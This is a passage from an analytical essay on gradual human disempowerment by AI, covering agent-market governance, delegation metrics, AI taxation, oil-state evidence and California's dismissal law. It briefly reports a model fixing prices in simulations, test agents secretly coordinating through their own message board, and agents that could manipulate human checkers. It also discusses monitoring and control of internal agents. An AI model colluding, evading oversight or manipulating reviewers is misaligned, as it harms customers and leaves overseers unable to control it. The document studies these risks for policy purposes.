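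Opus 4.8 often recognised that these were simulations and may have treated price-fixing as part of a game, so we can't tell from the results how often it would fix prices for real customers.

### Difficulties in running such a market

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that nobody can fully seal off a useful market. Agents are valuable because they can pay suppliers, change software and send messages, but they can also use these abilities to do damage outside the market. The researchers suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, and learning which connections are safe before adding more. This is sensible, but the restrictions give businesses a reason to use less restricted agents elsewhere. The rules also wouldn't cover agents that never enter the market, such as those that set up their own message board in OpenAI's test.

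Safer agents may cost more to run and lose customers. Suppose an ordinary agent charges $1.00 for a job, and one job in 100 causes $50 of damage. A safer agent charges $1.10 and causes the same damage once in 200 jobs. If the customer suffers the damage, the safer agent reduces their average loss by 25 cents per job for an extra 10 cents. A trusted safety certificate, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend, would then be enough to persuade the customer to choose the safer agent.

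If someone else suffers the damage, the certificate gives the customer no financial reason to pay more for the safer agent. The agents' owners would have to be liable for the damage. They would then add the expected damage to their prices, so the ordinary agent would cost $1.50 and the safer one $1.35. This would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of alignment that Greenblatt and his critics argued about. But it works only if investigators can trace the damage to the right agent, which Tomašev and colleagues expect to be difficult when many agents contribute. They suggest treating a group of agents like a company, which can be liable as a whole even when no employee is fully responsible.

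People can't check everything either. At one minute each, checking the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would take one person almost 1,170 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Agents might also deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated monitoring to help human overseers. They also think weaker AI systems might be able to supervise stronger ones, but say this needs more research. Until then, either the market would have to limit how much its agents do, or people would see only a small sample of it.

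Whoever runs the market would also gain a great deal of power. They could exclude a competitor's agents, freeze its assets or read its records. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could take control of the market and use its safeguards for their own purposes. They call for several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene, and for limits on how much power any group of agents or their owner can accumulate. They don't explain how to keep those bodies independent, and they call the conflict between central enforcement and the risk of capture a fundamental tension.

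A well-run market would still do nothing to preserve human leverage, which would take other measures, such as taxes that fund households.

### What companies could use now

Standards for connecting agents already exist. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to link AI systems to sources of data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 to let agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could contribute as much to a patchwork AGI as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents becomes almost free, companies may adopt agents faster than anyone can build the safeguards, many of which still need to be developed.

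A company could start with its own agents. It already controls the computers they run on, knows who is responsible for them and can stop them without a new law. OpenAI could have given each of its test agents an identity, recorded their messages and stopped the test automatically when agents that were supposed to work alone began to communicate. Deposits would make little sense within one company, because it would be paying itself. A public market with agents from many owners would need courts to settle who pays for damage, and other countries would need similar standards to keep owners from moving their agents to wherever the rules were weakest.

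## Measuring what has been delegated to AI

The rules of a regulated market would cover only the agents inside it. Across a whole economy, people and institutions hand work to AI systems one decision at a time, and nobody has to approve the total. They could hand over a great deal of work before anyone noticed, which is why Kulveit and colleagues list measurement first among their interventions.

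Developers test what their models can do, but these tests don't show how much anyone relies on a model. Suppose a developer finds that its model can decide benefits claims as accurately as a trained official. It would get the same result whether no agency used the model or every agency had replaced its officials with it. Tests of a single model also don't show how much an agency depends on several models from different companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside AI companies.

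### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

The measures they propose cover three areas:

- **The economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Politics:** AI's part in legal processes, policymaking and security services; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes; and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.
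- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content made by people, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.

They would also track AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where power in one area turns into power in another.

Some of these measures need a definition before anyone can collect data. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for an AI system that replaces staff who cost $5 million. AI's contribution to GDP could be counted as the $1 million paid for the system or the $5 million of work it replaces. Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure, because payments leave records and banks could mark those an agent made without approval.

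Some measures would also give a warning too late. Labour's share of GDP, for example, would fall only after firms had replaced many people. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work. An accountancy firm might stop hiring trainees years before AI could replace its senior accountants, so trainee numbers could be an earlier sign than labour's share of GDP.

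### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs one of the largest regular surveys of AI use. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks.

The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. It stood at 25.0% on November 1. The U.S. Census Bureau also asks businesses about their plans. In its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, which turned out to be about right. A note from the Federal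 Reserve (2026) finds that plans were also a good guide in the first half of 2025, so they could give governments some advance warning.

Changes in wording make the longer trend hard to read. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about using AI in "producing goods or services". In September 2025, about 12% of businesses with at least 250 employees said yes. By February 2026, when the question covered any business function, about 30% said yes. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* took a fall in the older figures as a sign of weak demand, but noted that firms might interpret the question in different ways.

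In October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey question to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of businesses that didn't know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share saying yes hardly changed. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but this is a poor time to change the question because the trend is slow and a change in wording could obscure it.

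Measured adoption also depends on whether the unit is the firm or the worker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put adoption at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Bureau's figure with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025.

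None of these figures measures dependence, because a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails and a firm that lets AI set all its prices would both report using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

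Surveys that ask how people use AI come closer to measuring delegation. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey in which only 6% of the small-business workers who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of the Census paper, reports that two-thirds of adopters mainly used AI to support people's tasks and that 2% reported job cuts because of it. On this evidence, most American firms could still manage without AI, though a few may already depend on it heavily.

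### Automating and assisting

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude, sorting conversations into automation, where Claude does the task itself, and augmentation, where it works on the task with the user. In the first edition, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, making up nearly eight in ten of their interactions in the September 2025 edition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

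Anthropic (2026) later added other measures, including how much autonomy users give Claude, how complex the tasks are and how often Claude succeeds. Anthropic produces these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so counting the tasks people give it overstates how much work it can take over.

The index covers one company's products, and a Claude model does the rating. Its split between automation and augmentation also doesn't measure how serious the delegated decisions are. Translating a menu for a café owner counts as automation, though very little is at stake. If a manager discusses redundancies with Claude for an hour and then follows its advice on whom to dismiss, that counts as augmentation, even though Claude has in effect made a serious decision. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios that the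 line between fully delegating a task and working on it together is subtle.

### How much AI research AI leads

Anthropic has also begun to measure delegation internally. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first is the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic worked out the levels from internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026,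 Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model might misjudge how much models like itself contributed, and a new model might rate the same work differently from an old one. Anthropic would therefore need to re-rate older records whenever it changed the rating model, and have people outside the company check a sample. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for these measurements.

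The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed-up. Suppose AI instantly did 26 days of work on a project that used to take 100 days, and everything else took as long as before. The project would take 74 days, so it would be about 1.35 times as fast. In reality, AI-led work takes some time, and AI speeds up much of the other work too. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet think the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

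People can check little of the agents' activity themselves. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses harmful actions. Outside testers could find out by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

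Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, partly so that they can monitor these figures. The first results suggest this may be hard to do in public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

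### Whether people keep their own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude was weakening people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

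The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. Because they usually can't tell from a transcript what someone truly values, the ratings mostly describe the potential for harm.

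Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write whole series of romantic messages, and some regretted sending them.

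The researchers also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on. They don't know why, though the kinds of users who give feedback may have changed. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than average, so training a model on immediate approval could make the problem worse. Work on individual models could help directly here, for example by training them on how people feel about the advice weeks later.

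Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels and a "moderate" case rated "severe" would count as a near match. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could easily have missed people who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it.

Sharma and colleagues study individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues write about whole institutions. A lawyer could use Claude carefully, keep her own judgement in every conversation, and still lose her job because her clients needed fewer lawyers. Sharma and colleagues would find no disempowerment in her transcripts. They do suggest that what happens to individuals could affect institutions. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work doesn't reflect their members' values,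 important work could drift away from what people want even before AI replaces them.

Most of these detailed figures come from the company that sells the product. Independent bodies have tended to measure AI itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for instance, covers research, technical performance, the economy, policy and public opinion, and warns that the data needed to track AI's impact is lagging. An independent index of human influence would need information that firms and agencies don't routinely publish, such as who can overrule an AI system and whether anybody could do its work if it stopped.

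### Two agencies with the same level of use

Use, authority and reversibility can differ greatly. Suppose two agencies each receive 10,000 benefits claims a month, and both let an AI system decide 60% of them. A caseworker can decide 100 claims a month, so each agency once employed 100 caseworkers and now needs 40.

The first agency keeps 70 staff. The extra 30 check samples of the system's decisions and regularly decide ordinary claims themselves. The agency also keeps complete files, with the reasons for every decision. The second agency keeps just the 40 staff it needs, who now see only unusual claims. It leaves the files with the company that supplies the system.

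Then both lose the system, perhaps because a court finds a fault in it. The first agency needs three months to hire and train enough people. The second needs a year, because it has to recover its files and has few people left who can teach newcomers to handle ordinary claims.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims decided by AI** | 60% | 60% |
| **Caseworkers kept** | 70 | 40 |
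| **Claims staff can decide each month** | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| **Time to restore full staffing** | 3 months | 12 months |
| **Backlog by then** | 9,000 | 72,000 |

The first agency's backlog is less than a month's claims, and the second's is more than seven months' worth. But if a caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the first agency spends an extra $2.4 million a year on staff, which is half of what the second saves by using AI. A finance ministry that looked only at cost and AI use would think the second agency was better run.

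Existing measures would mostly fail to tell the two agencies apart. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, two businesses like these would both report using AI and cutting jobs. The Economic Index would class the claims as automated in both cases, and Epoch's scale would put both at the same level. Payroll data would show that one agency had more staff, but not whether those staff still knew how to decide an ordinary claim.

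The closest existing measure is Sharma and colleagues' reliance scale, which runs from a person who functions normally without AI to one who can't function without it. Somebody would have to apply the same idea to institutions, most directly through a drill. For one week each year, an agency would have its staff decide a random sample of the claims that AI normally decides, using only files the agency holds. Auditors would record how long the staff took and how many mistakes they made.

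Authority has to be tested separately. If an agency's system only recommends decisions and an official has to approve each one, the official formally decides. But if approval takes three seconds, the system is probably making the decision. A low rate of overruling doesn't prove this, because the recommendations may nearly always be right. To find out, the agency could mix 100 deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and correct them before they affected anybody. If officials caught 90, they would still be exercising judgement, but if they caught only 10, their approval would be a very weak check on the system.

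A US executive order of September 2026 created America.gov, where people can ask an AI system about federal services and, in some cases, complete transactions. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, agencies will keep control of their own records, systems and legal responsibilities. This should make this delegation easier to reverse, as long as the agencies also keep people who can do the work.

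Even if every agency passed its own drill, they might not all be able to recover at once. Suppose ten agencies like the first use the same supplier, and each plans to rehire 30 people from the same pool of 100 former caseworkers. Any one agency could do this, but all ten would need 300 people. This is the kind of danger meant by distributed-agency risk, since each plan is sensible but they would fail together. A national measure would therefore have to record which suppliers and models the agencies share, as well as how each agency would cope alone.

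### What a measurement should trigger

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a dangerous weapon, for example, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before release. The developer controls the model, runs the tests and can delay the release. A country's dependence on AI is harder to limit this way because no single organisation controls it, and by the time measurements show heavy dependence, people are already using the services that would have to be restricted.

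Gradual change causes problems even for capability thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A delegation threshold could fail in the same way, since the second agency lost the ability to take its work back when AI was deciding only 60% of claims.

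No single survey result is likely to look like an emergency. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the Census Bureau's figure for AI use rose by an average of about a third of a percentage point per survey, but it fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026. A trigger based on such data would have to use averages over several months.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreement on where helpful delegation becomes harmful dependence. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with where the tipping points lie. People can lose a skill without losing control, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A fixed limit on AI's share of the work wouldn't make much sense either. AI could sort 99% of a hospital's post without much risk, while letting it make 5% of decisions about detaining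 patients might be far too much.

But a government can set thresholds without finding one dividing line for everything, by asking how much harm an interruption would cause and how long people could tolerate it. If claimants could manage a two-month delay, the limit for each agency would be a projected backlog of 20,000 claims. The first agency would be well below that limit and the second far above it. Choosing two months is still a political judgement, but people can argue about how long a family can wait for a payment without first agreeing on what counts as dependence. Authority would need its own limits, because a system may be making decisions that people don't want a machine to make even if the agency could switch it off tomorrow.

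The first response to a bad result should demand little of the agency, because a government is unlikely to shut down a service that works. The rules could require an agency above the limit to publish the result and repeat the drill within six months. If it failed again, it could be required to recover its files and retrain staff before giving AI any more cases. It would have to take work back from AI only if that failed too. The rules should also name the person who has to act, since OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the July attack and let the tests continue.

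Some triggers should combine two measurements. If Claude came to lead 52% of Anthropic's research while people still reviewed about 50 flagged cases a week, oversight would probably have thinned, though either figure alone might not look alarming. A rule could require human review to grow with the share of work that AI leads.

Institutions would have a reason to understate their dependence on AI. An agency could keep 30 caseworkers on its payroll who never decide a claim, or prepare its best people for a drill it knew was coming. Auditors would therefore need to choose the week of the drill and the staff who take part. Private firms would have a stronger incentive, because spare staff cost money that rivals could save. A regulator would have to require drills of every firm that provides the same essential service.

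## Taxing AI income and requiring human decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that if their people lose influence, governments could respond by taxing AI revenue progressively and requiring people to oversee critical decisions. These measures protect different parts of human leverage, since the tax would replace lost wages and the oversight rules would keep people in positions where firms and states can't act without them. Both are network-level measures, and a legislature could pass either without waiting for better AI models.

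### How large the tax would have to be

Workers now receive about 60% of US GDP. If AI took over so much work that their share fell to 20%, the other 80% would go to the owners of companies, machines, software and land. To give households back the 40 points they lost, the government would have to tax away half of the owners' share.

Economic growth changes the sums. The table sets GDP at 100 before AI, and shows what happens if it stays the same or doubles.

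| | Before | Same GDP | GDP doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| **All other income** | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| **Tax on other income that restores workers' 60% share** | – | 50% | 50% |
| **Tax on other income that restores workers' old income** | – | 50% | 12.5% |

If GDP tripled, wages would be back at 60 without any tax. People would then be as well off as before, on average, unless AI had pushed up the price of land and energy. But their share of the economy would have shrunk to a third of what it was, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

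A real tax would probably need a higher rate than the table suggests, because some of the other income pays for replacing worn-out equipment. If replacement took 15 of the 80 points, the government would need 40 of the remaining 65, or about 62%.

A much smaller tax could be justified even if wages hold up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour is subject to taxes, social contributions and safety rules, while AI has few equivalents. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages, so a worker on $50,000 costs it $53,825. An AI system that did the same work for $53,000 would be cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than the worker's pay. Taxing the two equally would remove this reason to replace people, but would raise far less than 40% of GDP.

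It is also hard to define AI income. A bank that uses AI to approve loans earns money from the model and from its deposits, branches and reputation. If only the AI part were taxable, the bank would attribute as little income as possible to AI. A tax on all profits avoids this problem, but it also falls on companies that still employ many people.

Recent proposals have been modest by comparison. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that the government might take about 3% of AI companies' revenue. Even if that revenue equalled 80% of GDP, the tax would raise only 2.4 of the 40 missing percentage points. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders and his committee staff proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. The tax law Congress passed that July did partly the opposite, permanently letting companies deduct the full cost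 of most new equipment at once.

### Why an income doesn't replace a job

Payments to households would preserve one kind of leverage. Companies would still need customers, and customers could still boycott them or choose what to buy.

Government payments can replace workers' wages, but not the bargaining power they get from being able to strike. Suppose 200 people run a power station. If they stop work, the town loses its electricity, so the owner has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose AI runs the station with five people, and the other 195 receive government payments equal to their old wages. They are no poorer, but they can no longer cut off the town's electricity by striking.

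They can't usefully withhold taxes either. If the government sends a household $40,000 and asks for $10,000 back in tax, and the household refuses to pay, the government could send $30,000 the next time.

Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Redistribution relies on the state to repair the economy, but the state has been responsive to citizens partly because it needed their work and taxes. Once the state distributes most of people's income, it has economic leverage over them. The companies that pay the tax may also gain influence. If ten AI companies supplied half of a government's revenue, ministers would have good reason to listen to them.

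Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They depend heavily on the state and few of them work, yet democratic governments are often afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to become pensioners. But their countries still depend on other people's work, and there has never been a democracy in which almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

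### Evidence from oil states

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest comparison. If the shifted-burden argument is right, we should expect their governments to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that have to tax them.

Much of the research supports this for autocracies. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. It cites a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960. But many of the richest oil autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, so other features of the region's history might explain part of the pattern.

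Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that the usual comparisons between countries are misleading. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and any of these could explain why only one is a democracy. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, and found that countries didn't become less democratic as they grew more reliant on natural resources. In the published version (2011), they identify lasting national differences that researchers hadn't measured as the most serious source of error in earlier work.

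Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that both sides were partly right. The data began in 1800, but as late as 1949 only four countries produced a significant amount of oil. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

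They also dispute how Haber and Menaldo interpreted 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most of these countries had become more democratic over time, which seemed to show that oil did not hold back democracy. But the relevant comparison is with countries without oil, which had moved much further towards democracy over the same period. This reply is convincing, although it relies on historical records and can't rule out every other cause.

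They say the change happened because governments began to receive the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and could then use oil revenue to fund patronage and keep taxes low.

While AI companies keep most of their profits, a government still has to raise money from its citizens. A heavy tax on AI income would remove that need, as nationalisation did for the oil states. The same tax that supports household incomes could therefore cause the political problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Leaving the money with the companies would hardly be better, because people would then have neither the income nor the political leverage.

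The findings are less alarming for countries that are already democratic. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no such benefit. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* examined 12 countries that had experienced oil shocks, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. Most became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but countries that were already highly democratic did not.

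Bergougui and Murshed (2020) reached a similar result for 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. Oil appeared to harm democracy when their analysis left out the institutions a country already had. Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, though the country has produced it only since 2019.

Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil wealth well. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A guideline lets the government spend about 3% of the fund each year, which adds about $9,000 per citizen to the national budget. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall,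 but it doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state no longer needs its people's work or taxes.

Norway also differs from unsuccessful resource states in ways other than its institutions. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares AI with oil, objected that Norway and the Congo have too little in common for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain Norway's success.

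Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,000. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like other spending. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the payment.

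Alaskans couldn't respond by withholding income tax because they no longer paid any. They could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. The legislature has still kept most payments below what the old formula would have given, so voting gave Alaskans some influence over the dividend but didn't guarantee its size.

The oil evidence may understate the danger in one respect. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, officials and doctors, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace many of them.

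### Cash, ownership and political rights

Government cash payments are the quickest way to help people who lose their wages, but also the easiest to take away. Suppose a household could receive $20,000 a year either as a government payment or as dividends on shares it owned. The government could cut the payment in its next budget. It would have to seize the shares or tax them heavily to take away the dividends, and every other shareholder would have a reason to object.

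The difficulty is owning enough shares. At a return of 3% a year, a household would need about $667,000 of shares to receive $20,000 a year. The July 2025 tax law gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account invested in company shares. If the account grew by 7% a year, it would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18. These accounts spread ownership a little, but the deposit would have to be about 200 times larger to provide $20,000 a year.

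People can also sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed the money. A public fund can prevent this by holding the shares for everyone, but whoever runs the fund then votes on people's behalf. If the government runs it, people depend on the state again.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. A fund that kept buying into new companies would partly avoid this problem, but it would receive no income from AI systems that have no owner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' right to own assets, which would close that gap if governments could enforce it.

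Stronger political rights would address the shifted burden more directly. A constitution could guarantee a minimum payment, let people sue if they didn't receive it, and require a referendum to reduce it. Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. These rights would still depend on officials, judges and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that giving voters more direct control could leave the state more exposed to AI systems that shape what voters believe.

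The order in which countries adopt the three measures probably matters more than which one they choose. Norway, for example, had strong institutions before it had oil money. Workers are in a good position to demand shares and constitutional guarantees while they can still strike, but they may get neither if they wait until AI has replaced them. Cash payments could come later, when people need them.

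Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using AI taxes to subsidise human work in important sectors, and *The Intelligence Curse* recommends AI that helps people do their jobs over AI that replaces them. Such jobs would preserve more leverage than cash payments if employers needed the people in them. But a subsidised clerk whose work AI could take over overnight has little leverage in a strike unless the law requires a person to do the job.

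### California's ban on AI-only dismissals

California passed a law of this kind on September 30, 2026. In an OECD survey reported in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90% of American managers said they already had at least one software tool for managing staff, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to any automated system that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, including simple statistical software as well as advanced AI. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

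If the employer relies "primarily" on an automated system, a person must corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied mainly on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

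The law covers private employers, state and local government, and labour contractors. It doesn't cover gig workers, whom an earlier version protected. A union can agree to waive it, but only if the agreement says so clearly, sets out pay and conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that employers need to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft, space, defence or national security.

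The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because workers can rarely see how their employer reached a decision. However, National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to.

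The penalty is only $500 for each violation. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120. An employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping the review if the chance of being penalized was below 24%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which are likely to worry a large employer more.

The final law is much weaker than its predecessors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because it would have imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). An earlier version of the 2026 bill required a human reviewer to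 investigate independently whenever a system helped with a dismissal, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The loss of that investigation could matter. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer who seems to have handled half as many parcels as her colleagues, but her scanner was broken. If her manager checks the data behind the recommendation, the manager will see the same low number and confirm the recommendation. A manager required to investigate independently would probably talk to her and find out about the scanner. The final law allows either kind of check.

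None of this stops an employer from replacing its workers with AI. A company could dismiss 1,000 people because software now does their jobs, as long as a person makes the decision. Employers already have to give notice before mass layoffs, and from January 2027 a companion law, SB 951, will require them to include which jobs and tasks they are automating. The state will publish summaries of the notices. This should help researchers measure displacement, but the law gives workers no power to prevent it.

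Other new California laws reserve professional decisions for humans. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, and Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not hand core legal work entirely to AI. These laws give people more leverage than the dismissal rule does, because they keep employers dependent on doctors and lawyers, who could still strike or refuse an instruction.

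### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

A law that requires a human decision achieves little if the person approves whatever the machine recommends. Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one result in 100, though the low rate alone doesn't prove that they were careless.

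Experiments can test this by making the software wrong on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from about 82% to 45%.

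Reviewers did better in a real child-protection service. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval.

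The difference may come from what the reviewers could see. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The radiologists saw the same image the AI had supposedly assessed. If this explanation is right, the warehouse manager needs evidence from outside the software, and an independent investigation is worth its extra cost.

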